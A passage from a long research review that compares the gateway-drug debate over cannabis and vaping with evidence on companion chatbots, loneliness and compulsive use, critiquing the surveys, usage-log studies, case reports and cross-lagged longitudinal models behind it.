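Reviewers have not settled whether cannabis use leads people to use other drugs. Nöel and Wang examined 23 studies of people and animals and concluded that the evidence did not yet establish a causal link. Nkansah-Amankra and Minelli (2016), in *"Gateway hypothesis" and early drug use*, followed 11,194 Americans over 14 years. Drug use in early adolescence predicted illegal drug use in later adolescence, but not consistently into adulthood. Lynskey and Agrawal conclude that researchers have been unable to rule out a causal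 effect, partly because twin studies, which control for shared family background, still find an association. They add that any such effect would be far smaller than people usually assume.

### E-cigarettes

The argument resumed when teenagers started vaping. Selya (2024), in *The "Gateway" hypothesis*, reviews the evidence on whether e-cigarettes lead young people to smoke and concludes that common liability is the better explanation. She works for a private company, Pinney Associates, and co-wrote several of the studies she cites in support.

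In one group of young Americans who had never smoked, 27.5% of those who used e-cigarettes in 2018 had tried a cigarette by 2019, compared with 2.4% of those who had never vaped. Many other studies have found a gap in the same direction. In 2018 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, found "substantial evidence" that vaping increases young people's risk of ever smoking. The argument for this view is that the finding is consistent, vaping comes first in many of the studies, and vaping could plausibly lead to smoking, for example through nicotine dependence. Selya replies that consistent results are weak evidence if every study has the same flaw.

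She shows how the association changes as researchers adjust for more of the risks that vaping and smoking share. The table gives odds ratios from three studies she discusses, by Leventhal and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Kim and Selya. An odds ratio of 2 means vapers had twice the odds of smoking as non-vapers, and 1 means no association. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

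| Study | Little or no adjustment | Intermediate adjustment | Most thorough adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leventhal and colleagues | 2.65 | not reported | 1.75 (1.10–2.77) |
| Sun and colleagues | 4.07 | 2.28 | 1.35 (0.84–2.16) |
| Kim and Selya | 35.86 | 4.45 | 2.17 (0.62–7.63) |

Sun and colleagues first adjusted only for demographic characteristics such as age. They then added tobacco use by family and friends, and finally the young people's openness to smoking and their use of other tobacco products, alcohol and cannabis. Kim and Selya adjusted their last two figures for the same risks, but used a different statistical method for the final one.

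The shrinking ratios are strong evidence that much of the original association was due to confounding. They don't support Selya's stronger claim that prior disposition fully explains later smoking in some studies. The confidence interval from Sun and colleagues still includes a doubling of the odds, and Kim and Selya's includes a sevenfold increase.

Studies can also adjust for too little or too much. Selya cites a review that found 34 risk factors common to vaping and smoking, but most studies included only 5 to 14 of them, so some confounding probably remains. But vaping may itself make a teenager more open to smoking or more likely to try other tobacco products. If it does, adjusting for those factors would remove part of a real effect.

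Selya also cites a British study in which teenagers who vaped at 14 were more likely to smoke at 17, and those who smoked at 14 were more likely to vape at 17. The two associations were similar in strength. Common liability predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if using each product led to using the other.

Population trends provide a different kind of test. If vaping had turned large numbers of teenagers into smokers, smoking should have been more common than it would have been without vaping. Among American students in their final year of school, smoking fell by 4.6% a year between 2004 and 2013 and by 14.1% a year between 2014 and 2017, when vaping was common. In another analysis, extending the earlier trend gave a predicted smoking rate of about 4.25% among American adolescents in 2018. The actual rate was about 1.9%.

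Such forecasts assume that the old trend would have continued, and tobacco laws also changed during this period. Vaping could have led some teenagers to smoke while keeping a larger number from smoking. The trends make a large net increase in smoking very unlikely, but Selya accepts that they cannot rule out a small gateway effect.

Some later reviewers have been more doubtful than the National Academies. *Critical appraisal of the European Union Scientific Committee on Health*, which criticises a draft opinion by the EU's scientific advisers, cites a European Respiratory Society review that considered shared risk factors a likely alternative explanation for the extra smoking among vapers. It also cites a Canadian study of 19,130 people in which the researchers thought common factors probably explain a substantial proportion of that extra smoking. Vaping may still explain some of the rest.

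The two sides are also partly talking about different outcomes. Eight of the ten studies that the National Academies reviewed counted anyone who had ever smoked, even a single puff. According to Selya, about two-thirds of young people who try a cigarette never become regular smokers. Kim and Selya found that after adjustment, vaping was still associated with ever having smoked, but no longer reliably with smoking in the past month. Vaping may lead some teenagers to try a cigarette without creating many regular smokers.

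### What carries over to chatbots

The order of use and dose-response will prove as little for companion chatbots as they did for cannabis. Compulsive use of a chatbot always comes after first use, so that order is no evidence that the chatbot caused it. For other outcomes, the order may only reflect which activity was available first. A teenager can open a chatbot years before she can legally place a bet, so if she later gambles compulsively, she will probably have used the chatbot first whether or not it contributed.

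A dose-response pattern will also appear if the people most at risk choose to chat the most. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the four-week ChatGPT trial, which helps, but people can differ in many ways that a loneliness score doesn't measure.

Chatbot researchers could copy the step-by-step adjustment from the vaping studies, as long as they measure the risks before people start using a chatbot. They should also ask when people first had the opportunity to use one. Morral and his colleagues could build their model only because the household surveys had asked that question about drugs. The surveys dropped the question after 1994. Adjustment will never cover every risk, so drug researchers have also looked for outside influences on use, such as changes in cigarette prices.

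The analogy's most basic limit is that the gateway hypothesis is about one drug leading to another, while the main worry about chatbots is compulsive use of the chatbot itself. Vaping is a closer comparison, and Selya admits that asking whether one nicotine product leads to another is almost circular. A true gateway study of chatbots would need a separate outcome, such as compulsive gambling or gaming.

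Chatbots also change much faster than drugs do. Tarter and colleagues could follow boys for a decade because alcohol stayed much the same throughout. A companion app may replace its model several times in a year, so people in a long study would use several different products under one name. A finding about one version may not apply to the next, so researchers need to record which version each person used.

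A company can also redesign its chatbot, which nobody can do with nicotine's effect on the brain. This weakens a practical conclusion that Tarter and colleagues drew from common liability, that prevention should focus on children's early behaviour problems instead of on risk factors specific to each drug. Removing a single chatbot feature might protect people who are already at risk, even if their risk comes from their disposition.

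Researchers can also run better experiments on chatbots than on drugs. No ethics committee would let them give teenagers cannabis to see whether they go on to use heroin. But Chai has randomly assigned its users to different versions of a chatbot, and researchers have assigned adults to spend weeks talking to one.

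## Surveys, usage records and case reports

Researchers can run experiments on chatbots, but most of the evidence so far comes from surveys that question people only once. These surveys cannot separate selection from harm, as the example of a thousand people showed. They can estimate how many people use companion chatbots and what those users are like, although even these estimates depend on what the researchers ask.

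### How many people use them

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published one of the largest surveys, covering people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) puts the sample at more than 16,000, while *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) gives 15,925. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up.

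Respondents who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness, though Gault doesn't say how much more. Only about 7% of all respondents lacked a close friend they saw in person, so at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had one.

Loneliness is also associated with heavy attachment to digital life in general. Век's *Исследование* (2026) reports that 42% of the young people with very high digital attachment were markedly lonely, compared with 20% of those with low attachment. The link between AI companions and loneliness may be one instance of this broader pattern. The pattern could arise because some people are predisposed to both loneliness and heavy digital attachment, or because several kinds of screen use each make people lonelier.

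Other surveys found similar figures. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. A third of them, about 9% of adult internet users, consider it a friend. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion.

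These figures are higher than the 11.8% of Character.AI users who named companionship as their main purpose because the survey questions differed. Far more people sometimes turn to a chatbot for company than use one mainly for that. A headline figure of a third is therefore a poor guide to how many people are at risk of compulsive use.

### Character.AI users and their chats

Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, measured well-being with six statements that users rated from 1 to 7. The statements included "I am satisfied with my life" and, scored in reverse, "I feel lonely". Zhang and colleagues call their coefficients standardised, but the baseline of about 4.6 in their models suggests that they left well-being on its seven-point scale. If so, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than people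 who used them equally intensively for other purposes. Single people scored lower than people in relationships by almost the same amount, 0.47 points.

In the link mentioned earlier between intensive use and well-being, well-being was 0.27 points higher for each standard deviation increase in intensity. But only one of the seven questions in the intensity scale asks about time spent per day, according to Zhang and colleagues' supplement. Others ask whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots, would be sorry to lose them, or feel at ease confiding in several of them. A high score may therefore reflect enthusiasm as much as heavy use.

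In the survey, users with fewer close ties were more likely to seek companionship, which is some evidence for selection, but weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who did so. Single people were slightly *less* likely to name companionship, though one would expect the opposite if people mainly used chatbots to fill a gap in their social lives. Network size had no detectable link with intensity of use.

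In a news summary, Stanford (2026) misstated one of the results by linking intense chatbot use among people with small social networks to poor well-being. People with small networks did have lower well-being, but the regression in the paper implies that, among them, more intense use went with higher well-being. Each standard deviation of intensity went with about 0.36 points more well-being for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average, compared with 0.14 points for someone whose network was one standard deviation above. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The survey is consistent with either interpretation because it was taken at a single point in time.

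The researchers also collected 4,664 chat sessions, averaging about 100 messages each, from 237 of the users. A language model classified 80% of the sessions as including users seeking emotional support and 68% as including romantic role-play. Some of the apparent support-seeking may have been fiction. One of the supplement's examples of emotional support is a user looking for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict, which sounds like a fantasy plot.

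The earlier figure of 92.9% for donors who had a companionship conversation is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. Only 47.8% of donors who did not name companionship as their main use had such a conversation. Both figures can be correct only if at least 86% of all donors named companionship as their main use, but donors were no more likely than other users to name it. The 92.9% figure should therefore be treated with caution.

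### Seven types of regular user

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Nearly all were American, and 60% were men. Most used Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika, usually for less than half an hour at a time. The most common reason for starting was curiosity about the technology (31%), while 12% started for companionship.

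People who had longer sessions tended to be slightly lonelier. The correlation was 0.10, so session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot had no detectable link with loneliness. Compulsive use, measured with an adapted scale of problematic internet use, correlated more strongly than loneliness did with both session length (0.30) and frequency of use (0.34).

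The researchers then built a model that explained about half the variation in loneliness. Most of that came from neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress) and having a small social network. Compulsive use had a smaller link to loneliness, and session length no longer had a clear link. This fits the idea that chatbots attract people already at risk, because the traits that best predicted loneliness were mostly ones people probably had before they used a chatbot. That is less certain for network size, because people might have lost some friends through chatbot use.

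Liu and colleagues suggest that longer sessions lead to compulsive use, which then makes people lonelier. The path they estimated was very small. Sessions one standard deviation longer went with 0.018 standard deviations more loneliness through compulsive use. Lonely people might equally lose control of their use first and have longer sessions as a result. The original version of the internet scale also asks about going online when feeling isolated, so loneliness itself could raise someone's score.

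The study is best known for sorting users into seven types. The table shows how many standard deviations each type's average was from the average of the whole sample.

| Type | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Compulsive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | +0.19 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | +0.68 | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely light | 15% | +0.05 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
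| Lonely moderate | 14% | −0.27 | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| AI-wary light | 12% | −0.31 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | −0.52 | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Disengaged light | 8% | −0.60 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users both score high on compulsive use, but only the lonely moderate users are lonelier than average. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar use can have very different outcomes, but the survey can't show whether chatbot use led to the difference in loneliness, because nobody measured these people before they started using chatbots.

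The types are also not well separated. A silhouette score measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so a typical user fitted the nearest other group about as well as their own. The groups did differ in loneliness and compulsive use, but some difference was almost guaranteed because the researchers had sorted people by traits chosen for their correlation with such measures. The seven types are useful descriptions, but a clinician could not reliably assign a new patient to one.

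### Heavy voice users of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used OpenAI's records, which outside researchers lack, to run automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with the model. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. People choose between voice and text, so the difference may arise because they prefer speaking when they want company.

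The researchers identified heavy users by repeatedly selecting the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day and keeping everyone selected. They followed the resulting group of about 6,000 people for three months and compared their use with that of a random sample of voice users. The classifiers generally flagged the heavy users' conversations more often, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional signs.

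This method selects people on a day when their use is extreme. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours after a bereavement joins the heavy-use group permanently, and her use will probably fall later whatever the product does. The researchers also assumed that heavy use and emotional use go together, so an emotionally dependent person who talks for 20 minutes a night would not enter the group.

A short survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users answered much like the other respondents, but were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of each group considered it a friend. The gap may be small because the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The averages may also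 hide a small group with strong feelings. Researchers could track changes in loneliness and dependence in the trial that ran alongside this analysis, but not from the usage records.

### Why the results conflict

Survey results conflict even on whether using chatbots for companionship is associated with better or worse well-being. The Japanese survey and the study of older people in Guangzhou both found an association with better well-being.

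| People surveyed | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: ages 15–22 in 16 countries | People who use AI as a companion and people who do not | Companion users lonelier |
| Zhang and colleagues: American Character.AI users | Companionship as main purpose and other purposes | Lower well-being with companionship |
| The same Character.AI users | More and less intensive use | Higher well-being with intensive use |
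| Liu and colleagues: mostly American regular users | Longer and shorter sessions | Slightly more loneliness with longer sessions |
| Japanese survey | Companion use | Better well-being, most strongly among very lonely people |
| Guangzhou survey: people aged 60 and over | Users and non-users | Less loneliness among users |

The choice of measure can reverse the result without any difference in culture, as the two Character.AI rows show.

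The age of the people studied also matters. Nearly every teenager can open a chatbot, so those who use one for company may differ from their peers mainly because they lack company. A 75-year-old who uses one has probably managed to set up a smartphone or has a relative who did it for her, and either could mean she was already less lonely than others her age. If so, young users would look lonelier than their peers and old users less lonely, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

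Culture may still matter. In the Gallup survey, almost half of the young Australians who used AI as a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. That difference doesn't fit a simple contrast between East Asia and the West. Gallup asked the same questions in Japan and 15 other countries, so comparing the loneliness gap country by country would test the effect of culture better than comparing separate studies that use different scales. Until someone does that, differences in measures and samples are enough to explain the disagreement.

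### When loneliness strengthens the link

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, the 2026 study whose six-item scale was mentioned earlier, found that the path to emotional dependence was stronger among lonelier people. This stronger association is not enough to establish a differential effect, in which chatbots are more dangerous for lonelier people than for others.

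Suppose that chatbot use has no effect on dependence, and that people prone to dependence score 5 on a dependence scale while everyone else scores 2. Among lonely people, the prone ones tend to become heavy users, so they make up 60% of heavy users and 20% of light users. Among people who are not lonely, most heavy users are curious or writing stories, so prone people make up 30% of heavy users and 20% of light users.

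Lonely heavy users would then average 3.8 and lonely light users 2.6, a gap of 1.2. For people who aren't lonely, the averages would be 2.9 and 2.6, a gap of 0.3. The link between use and dependence would be four times as strong among lonely people, even with no effect from the chatbot, because selection was stronger in that group. Dependence might also come first and leave people lonelier. In addition, the study's scale partly counts comfort-seeking as dependence, as noted earlier.

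The Character.AI survey found no such pattern for social ties. Companionship use was about as strongly associated with lower well-being in people with many close ties as in people with few, and the data favoured a model with no difference between the two groups by about 6.5 to 1. The survey measured well-being instead of dependence, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But neither can show whom a chatbot harms most. To find out, researchers would need to compare what happens to lonely people and to others when something other than their own choice changes their chatbot use.

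### Who is missing from the samples

Surveys of current users leave out everyone who has quit. Zhang and colleagues studied active users, and Liu and colleagues required at least a month of weekly use. Those who remain will look healthier than users as a whole if people harmed by a chatbot tend to delete it, but less healthy if people leave because they have found friends.

This second kind of loss can be large. Suppose 1,000 lonely people start using a chatbot that has no effect, and within a year 400 of them stop being lonely for other reasons. A quarter of those 400 keep using it, as do three-quarters of the 600 who are still lonely. A survey of the 550 remaining users would find that 450 (82%) are lonely, although only 60% of the original 1,000 are still lonely. Researchers call this distortion survivor bias.

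Studying only users can even create a link that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose loneliness and enthusiasm for new technology are unrelated, and people take up a chatbot only if they are lonely, enthusiastic or both. Users who aren't enthusiasts must then all be lonely, while many enthusiasts aren't, so enthusiasts would be less lonely on average than other users. This could partly explain why the Character.AI users who scored high on intensity, a scale that includes pride in using chatbots, reported higher well-being.

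Volunteers add another problem. Zhang and colleagues compared the 237 people who donated their chats with the 894 who did not. Each additional point of well-being went with about 17% lower odds of donating, and each additional unit of intensity with about 43% lower odds. Single people and those more willing to confide in chatbots were more likely to donate. (A sentence in the supplement says that donors were more intensive users, but the table beside it and the table's caption show the reverse.)

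So the chats probably over-represent unhappy people who confide a lot, and under-represent the most intensive users, who matter most for questions about compulsive use. The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate their chats and uses that estimate to adjust the main result. But they based the estimate on age, gender, relationship status and length of use, and left out well-being and intensity of use. The method can allow for some unmeasured differences, but only under strong assumptions, so the bias may well remain.

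### Case reports and lawsuits

Surveys miss some people who appear in clinics and courts. Liu and colleagues mention a teenager who died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI extensively. His mother sued the company that year.

A detailed history can show things about one person that a questionnaire cannot. Chat logs are dated, so a doctor or a court may be able to establish whether someone's mood fell before or after the first conversation, whether they kept chatting after their parents took their phone, and exactly what the chatbot wrote when they mentioned self-harm. Doctors who suspect a drug caused a reaction also ask whether the reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when the patient took it again. They could ask the same about a chatbot, because outages and failed attempts to quit interrupt people's use.

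One Character.AI user in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they had spent all their free time with the characters and avoided responsibilities to do so. During outages, they refreshed the page obsessively until the site came back. This is good evidence that the person had trouble controlling their use, but it doesn't show whether they would have played a video game just as compulsively if they hadn't used Character.AI.

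Cases also can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar users were unharmed or how many harmed users went unnoticed. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 million Character.AI users in 2024. At an annual suicide rate of 10 per 100,000, about 2,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. Some would have used it heavily in their last weeks, perhaps because they were in distress. The app could still have contributed to particular deaths, but we couldn't tell how many by counting deaths among its users.

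Lawsuits are also selective because families sue when they believe a product caused the harm and a lawyer thinks they can win. People whom a chatbot helped have no reason to go to court. A complaint gives only one side's account, and many cases settle before a judge or jury tests it. But a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that outside researchers rarely see. These may show what the company knew about its heaviest users and whether it tested how engagement tuning affected them.

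Drug regulators treat reports of suspected reactions as signals, which they use to decide what to investigate. Chatbot researchers could use case histories the same way. If several families described teenagers who stopped sleeping after a companion chatbot began sending messages at night, researchers could switch off those messages in a trial and measure participants' sleep.

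## Studies that follow the same people over months

Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can see whether heavy chatbot use came before loneliness or after it. They usually analyse the answers with a cross-lagged model, which has one equation for each direction. If L is loneliness, U is chatbot use, and 1 and 2 are the first and second surveys, the equations are:

L2 = a·L1 + b·U1 + error

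U2 = c·U1 + d·L1 + error

The coefficients a and c measure stability, or how well a person's earlier score predicts the later one. The coefficient b is positive if, among people who were equally lonely at the first survey, the heavier users are lonelier at the second, as they should be if chatbots are harmful. The coefficient d is positive if lonely people end up using chatbots more than others who started from the same level of use, as selection predicts.

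### How a lasting trait can imitate cause and effect

A positive b is limited evidence of harm. The people compared were equally lonely on the first survey, but one survey is a poor measure of how lonely someone usually is.

Suppose 100 of 200 people are prone to isolation. In any month, each of them has an 80% chance of being lonely and a 70% chance of using a chatbot. For the other 100 people, the chances are 20% and 30%. Each month's outcomes are independent of earlier months, so neither loneliness nor chatbot use affects the other in later months.

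| At the first survey | People | Lonely at the second survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, uses a chatbot | 62 | 46 | 74% |
| Lonely, doesn't use one | 38 | 22 | 58% |
| Not lonely, uses a chatbot | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| Not lonely, doesn't use one | 62 | 16 | 26% |

Whether or not people were lonely at first, chatbot users are 16 percentage points more likely than non-users to be lonely later, so b is 0.16 even though the chatbot has harmed nobody. Of the 62 users who were lonely at first, 56 are prone to isolation, so most of them will be lonely again. Of the 38 non-users who were lonely at first, 14 are not prone to isolation and were just having a bad month.

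In the same example d is 0.21, although loneliness doesn't affect use either. d is the larger of the two numbers only because chatbot use varies more from month to month than loneliness does here, so adjusting for a single earlier report of use removes less of the lasting difference between people. A researcher who compared the two numbers might wrongly conclude that selection is stronger than harm.

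Studies of older technologies show how much this could matter. Fam and Männikkö (2025), in *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use*, pooled 26 longitudinal studies of 24,798 people, covering games, smartphones, social media and the internet in general. Loneliness had a correlation of 0.28 with later problematic use, and problematic use had a correlation of 0.29 with later loneliness. After adjustment for the earlier level of the outcome, the figures fell to 0.10 and 0.09. The adjustment uses this formula:

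β = (r_Y1 − r_Y2 × r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

Y is the later outcome, 1 is the suspected cause at the first survey, 2 is the outcome at the first survey, and each r is the correlation between two of them. Suppose a lasting trait keeps loneliness and problematic use correlated at 0.28, whether they are measured in the same survey or in different ones, and each has a correlation of 0.67 with its own earlier level. The formula then gives (0.28 − 0.67 × 0.28) / (1 − 0.28²), which is 0.10. A trait could therefore produce the pooled result even if neither loneliness nor problematic use causes the other.

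Fam and Männikkö also found that the adjusted links were about as strong in studies with long gaps between surveys as in studies with short ones. A lasting trait would produce that pattern, whereas a causal effect would probably build up or fade with time. This is only a hint that a trait explains the links, because the studies differed in many other ways.

### Comparing people with themselves

The random-intercept version of the model deals with lasting traits by splitting each score into two parts. One part is the person's usual level and the other is how far she is from it at a given survey. Researchers then apply the two equations only to the departures, written here in small letters:

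l2 = a·l1 + b·u1 + error

u2 = c·u1 + d·l1 + error

For example, a woman might usually chat three evenings a week and score 5 out of 10 for loneliness, then chat six evenings a week in March. The coefficient b now depends on whether people who, like her, chat more than usual are lonelier than *their own* usual level at the next survey. In the example of 200 people, both b and d would fall to zero. The method needs at least three surveys, because two are not enough to distinguish someone's usual level from a passing change.

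It still cannot rule out events that affect both use and loneliness. Suppose the woman's partner left her in March. She immediately starts chatting more because her evenings are empty, and she becomes lonelier over the next few months as their shared friends drift away. The extra chatting came before the extra loneliness but did not cause it. Researchers can ask about breakups and adjust for them, but they can't anticipate every event that might affect both.

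The random-intercept model can also miss real harm. If a chatbot made someone lonelier two years before the first survey and she has stayed that way, the model counts the added loneliness as part of her usual level. A person who chats for three hours every day throughout the study may be the kind of user people worry about, but she contributes almost nothing to b because her use never departs from its usual level.

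### Four surveys in four countries

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn ran the 12-month study mentioned earlier, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed adults four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Their average age was 40.

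Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These purposes included regular social conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions, so the study covers much more than companion chatbots. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey, and the average amount of social use did not change significantly over the year.

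Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with both a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and a broader, more stable measure of social connection.

| Measure | Did more chatbot use predict more loneliness later? | Did more loneliness predict more chatbot use later? |
|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes, according to Hedrih |
| Broader measure of social connection | No significant link | Yes |

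For the single question, the abstract reports only one direction, from use to isolation. If Hedrih is right that the link ran both ways, the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier, because the first appears on both measures and the second only on the single question.

That difference has at least two possible explanations. Chatbot use might change how isolated people feel within four months without changing how many people they can rely on. In that case the harm is real, but the broader measure changes too slowly to show it. Alternatively, the single question may give a false result because answers to it vary with mood that day. Adjusting for one earlier answer then removes only part of the effect of earlier isolation, as in the example of 200 people, and b can be positive even if the chatbot does nothing.

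A non-significant result on the broader measure also doesn't mean the effect is zero. One coefficient can be significant and the other not even when they are almost the same size, so researchers would have to test the difference between them to show that the two measures disagree.

Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link in this study. A period of depression could still explain it, and depression is not among the life events that Hedrih lists.

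This exploratory evidence makes it fairly likely that loneliness leads some people to chatbots, and possible that chatbots then make them lonelier. The study did not measure compulsive use, so it can't show whether either process results in it.

### A year with Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions* comes closer to the people this question is about. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again, on average 12 months later. They recorded how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. They then predicted well-being at the second survey with this equation:

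Well-being2 = a·Well-being1 + c·Use1 + b·Use2 + controls + error

Unlike the cross-lagged model, this equation includes chatbot use at the *second* survey, when the researchers also measured the outcome. The table shows the results in standard deviations. The indirect path is the first column of numbers multiplied by the second.

| Kind of use | Earlier use to later use | Later use to later well-being | Indirect path | Direct path from earlier use |
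|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from stated purpose | 0.23 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Confiding in chatbots | 0.29 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.04 (not significant) |

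Earlier use had no significant direct link to later well-being on any measure. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the indirect paths and conclude that sustained engagement predicts lower well-being. But these paths are tiny. One of −0.03 amounts to roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point well-being scale.

The indirect paths are also weaker evidence of harm than they appear. For intensity, the 0.42 means only that heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Only the −0.08 could be a sign of harm, and it links two sets of answers from the same survey. People who turned to Character.AI because their year went badly would contribute to that number. Adjusting for well-being at the first survey would not remove their influence, because their well-being fell afterwards.

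The researchers tried to address this by simulating each person's use at a point between the two surveys, as a weighted average of their earlier and later answers. The link with well-being stayed negative at every weighting, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But the link weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. That could mean that recent use matters most, or that low well-being was driving recent use. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations because it relies on the same two answers.

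The study also includes only half of the cross-lagged model. Its equation for later chatbot use includes earlier use but not earlier well-being, so it cannot show whether unhappy users went on to use chatbots more. Without that result, one cannot compare selection with harm.

The evidence that chatbots take time away from other people has a similar weakness. At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.14). But the first survey did not ask about time in person, so nobody knows whether it had fallen. The randomised trial mentioned earlier, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), compared a companion with word games and found no overall effect on social health or relationships.

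The study also found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey were more likely to use them for companionship a year later (0.32), even after adjusting for their earlier companionship use. The researchers suggest that repeated conversation can turn casual use into something more personal. A lasting trait could also produce this result, and the random-intercept model that could check for this needs more than two surveys. In the other direction, companionship use predicted more intensive use later when it was measured by stated purpose (0.40), but not when it was measured by users' own descriptions (0.03).

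### What happened to the other 63%

Of the original 1,182 participants, 743 (63%) did not answer the second survey. The researchers had no way to reach most of them, because about 60% of the original group had stopped using Prolific, the website where they were recruited. More than 90% of those still using it must have answered.

Although participants did not refuse en masse, those who left differed from those who stayed. Participants whose well-being was one standard deviation higher at the start had about 27% lower odds of returning for the second survey, and those whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher had about 37% lower odds. The second survey therefore under-represents heavy users who were doing well.

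Dropout like this can make raw averages misleading. Among Character.AI users, average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey, which covered all 1,182 people, and 4.41 in the second, which covered only the 439 who returned. Those who returned were less happy to begin with, so the difference between the two averages overstates any decline.

Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a Heckman model, as they had for donated chats in their earlier survey. This time they used well-being and intensity of use, as well as personal characteristics, to estimate who would return, which is a clear improvement. They also included the number of tasks each person had completed to clients' satisfaction on Prolific, which was useful because people with long records were much more likely to return. For the correction to work well, though, a person's record on Prolific must have no other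 connection to changes in well-being. That is doubtful, since people who do a lot of paid surveys may be short of money or spend much of their time at home.

The correction made almost no difference to the equation for well-being. This is mildly reassuring, but no correction based on the first survey can fully account for what happened afterwards. Suppose 100 heavy users look identical in the first survey, and over the year half get better and half get worse. If 20 of those who got better and 40 of those who got worse answer the second survey, two-thirds of the answers will come from people who got worse, and the first survey cannot be used to detect this.

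Folk and Dunn's study has a milder version of this problem. Hedrih reports that 979 people, or 46%, completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three. The remaining third completed only one or two, so their answers reveal little about how people changed.

### Chinese students and a meta-analysis

Shorter gaps between surveys make it easier to keep people in a study. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed students at four colleges in China three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. Of the 1,500 students who began, 1,200 completed all three surveys, and those who dropped out had been similar at the start to those who stayed.

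Hu measured how supported students felt by chatbots, not how much they used them. One item was "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for." The results point in two directions:

- Feeling more supported at the second survey predicted less loneliness at the third (−0.17). The same link between the first and second surveys was weak and not significant (−0.04).
- Feeling more supported predicted more anxiety about social situations at the next survey both times (0.16 each), and this anxiety predicted more loneliness (0.20 and 0.23).

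A chatbot could plausibly comfort a student while leaving her less used to talking to people. But socially anxious students may find chatbots especially supportive because a chatbot doesn't judge them. If their anxiety is a lasting trait, the statistical model could show the same links even when the chatbot has no effect.

Hu tried to account for lasting differences between students with a random-intercept model, but the software did not reach a stable solution. The ordinary model fit well only after Hu let scores at the first survey directly predict the same scores at the third. This suggests that lasting differences were present, because the first survey helped predict the third even after accounting for the second. The paper therefore describes its results as predictions, not causal effects.

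In the same study, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later among students with strong support from family and friends (−0.29), but there was no detectable link among students with weak support (−0.02). If this reflects a real effect, chatbots were least helpful to the students who most needed help. There was no sign that chatbot support made isolated students lonelier.

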